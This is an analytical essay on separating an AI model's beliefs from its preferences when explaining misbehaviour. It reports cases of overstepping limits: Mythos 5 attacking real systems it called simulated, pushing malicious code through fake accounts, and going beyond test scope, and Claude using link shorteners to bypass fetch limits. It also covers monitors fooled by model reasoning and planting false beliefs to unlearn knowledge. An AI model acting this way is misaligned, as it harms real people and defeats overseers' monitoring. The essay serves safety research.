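The belief may have come from the wish to finish. If so, correcting it won't be enough. When the researchers gave the unreleased model only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it never attacked them, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. When they changed the instructions so that it could end an impossible task without a penalty, it instead gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target.

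Anthropic also trained a copy of a half-trained Mythos 5 on additional tasks, including some that it couldn't legitimately complete and where only accepting failure was rewarded. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, this copy averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the half-trained model. Rewarding the model for accepting failure apparently also made it less likely to argue away inconvenient evidence. Another language model assigned the scores based on 12 simulated scenarios, so they may not carry over to real systems.

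Taking the stated belief at face value also made monitoring less effective. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reviews the record after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The same question applies to milder incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A model might do this because it mistook the limit for a technical fault, or because it recognised a rule and ignored it. A clearer error message would help only in the first case.

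### Good behaviour that depends on a belief

A model may behave well because it doesn't want to cause harm, or because it believes that someone is watching. Its test results could look the same either way. We can expect it to behave well in private too if it cares about the harm, but if it cares only about being caught, its behaviour may change as soon as it concludes that nobody will find out.

A second incident involving Mythos 5 led to a disagreement about this. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models had acted against real people during its security tests. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model was deliberately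 given internet access this time and went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

Newer Claude models did better in a simulated exercise based on these incidents. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have used changes in a model's beliefs, such as whether it is being tested, to reveal tendencies it otherwise conceals.

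Bad behaviour in a test can also depend on a belief. In the simulated exercise, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. If they really believed this and acted because of it, they might have refrained in the real world. But many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may incline a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. A model that is willing to attack anything it believes is simulated could then attack a real system by mistake.

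There is also reason to doubt that believing a situation is simulated determines whether a model attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report AISI's follow-up experiments, in which Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The researchers recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

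### Changing a belief without erasing the knowledge

Developers sometimes want a model to unlearn dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. One proposal is to train the model on synthetic documents that replace the true claims with false ones, so that it sincerely gives a useless answer.

Overwriting a belief doesn't necessarily erase what the model has stored. Slocum and colleagues trained probes that could still tell most planted falsehoods from true claims, so planting a claim can leave traces that further training might exploit. Suppose the dangerous secret were that cakes bake at 350°F, and a model had learned 450°F instead. Someone might also try to recover the secret by asking the model what temperature other people wrongly recommend.

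Even after developers erase a stored passage from a model, the model may still be able to infer the passage's content. For example, a model that can no longer recite a recipe may still work out the oven temperature from what it knows about ovens and batter. To check whether unlearning has worked, developers therefore have to look for the content itself, for beliefs that rest on it, and for other knowledge the model could use to reconstruct it.

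Planting a false claim may still be useful if it makes misuse fail more often. A would-be attacker who gets a confident, coherent wrong answer may not realise that it is wrong, but nor may a student or doctor with a legitimate reason for asking. A test like MASK would not detect the deception, because it would be the developers who were deceiving users, while the model would be saying what it believes.

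### Is behaviour enough?

One reasonable objection is that the distinction doesn't matter if we can stop models from doing dangerous things. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It can do this whether the model is mistaken, reckless or repeating something it has read. The monitor's better performance without Mythos 5's reasoning also seems to support ignoring what models say about their beliefs.

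However, the same monitor caught the unreleased model's attack only because that model had identified the harm in its written reasoning. Its actions alone did not trigger a warning, perhaps because they looked much like an ordinary security exercise.

A classifier also has to recognise an action as dangerous, and designers can't foresee every dangerous action. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. It had never given a model a security exercise with mixed evidence about whether the exercise was real and no permitted way to solve it. We need some idea of why a model acted as it did in other situations to predict what it will do in one that nobody has tested.

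Different pairs of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choices, which is the identification problem. Telling these pairs apart matters for safety because developers never see every situation, and the pairs they need to distinguish usually agree only on the cases observed so far. For example, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked real systems, but we would have expected them to respond quite differently to a notice about permission and a detail about realism. If two pairs would produce the same choices in every situation, it seems that choosing between them can't make anyone safer.

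### When the categories mislead

The word "belief" may have made Anthropic's first diagnosis worse. After Anthropic described the attacks as the result of a false belief, it was natural to see them mainly as a fault in the set-up. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting only which changes to the input altered which actions.

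Some results don't fit well under either belief or preference. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three turns came in between. Nothing suggests that it had forgotten or rejected the instruction, or that it cared more about the task three turns later. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model continues partly because it has already been doing so.

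The best reply is that the categories sometimes do help with prediction. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, for example, capable models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also state probabilities that don't add up and make choices that don't match them, yet we still find it useful to talk about what people believe.

Their questions were short, though, and the models had no obvious reason to misreport. Mythos 5's run lasted almost 1,900 actions. When the researchers paused it to ask about possible harm, it acknowledged harm 13% of the time normally and 27% when they described its answer as a private note. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's activations into English. At 19% of the 234 points where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation indicated that they were real, but the tool can invent things,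 so this didn't settle what the model believed either.

A model's stated belief is better evidence of what it believes in some settings than in others, so researchers have to check it against what the model does. Anthropic's first account relied too heavily on self-report, and distinguishing belief from assertion should help prevent that mistake.

### What planting false beliefs may cost

Many experiments that separate belief from memory and preference involve deliberately misleading a model. Critics worry that developers who do this will teach models to distrust them. A model already has to cope with errors and propaganda in its pretraining text and with users who lie to it. But later training is more like direct instruction. If a model learns that its developers put falsehoods there, it may also come to doubt the true things they teach it.

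One reply is to plant false beliefs only in research copies that the public never uses. This limits the damage, but a released model may not be sure that it isn't a research copy. Another is to tell the model that its training included some false documents about virology and nothing else misleading, without saying which documents they were. If a professor warned her students on the first day that she had altered a few dangerous details in the course, most of them would probably still trust her about everything else. Critics answer that the model would also learn from the warning that its developers are willing to use its training to deceive it.

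Nobody yet knows how large this downside is. The planted claims may also become harder to maintain as models get better at detecting that documents are synthetic or that a claim conflicts with other information they have. A model that detected one planted claim might search for others.

Safety sometimes depends on a model believing what its developers tell it, for example that a system is real, that a test has ended, or that it can report a problem without being penalised. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI attack with edited evidence, a plain statement that the host was on the public internet kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route, whereas subtler signs had failed. A model that had learned to expect such statements to be false might have treated this one as part of the simulation too.
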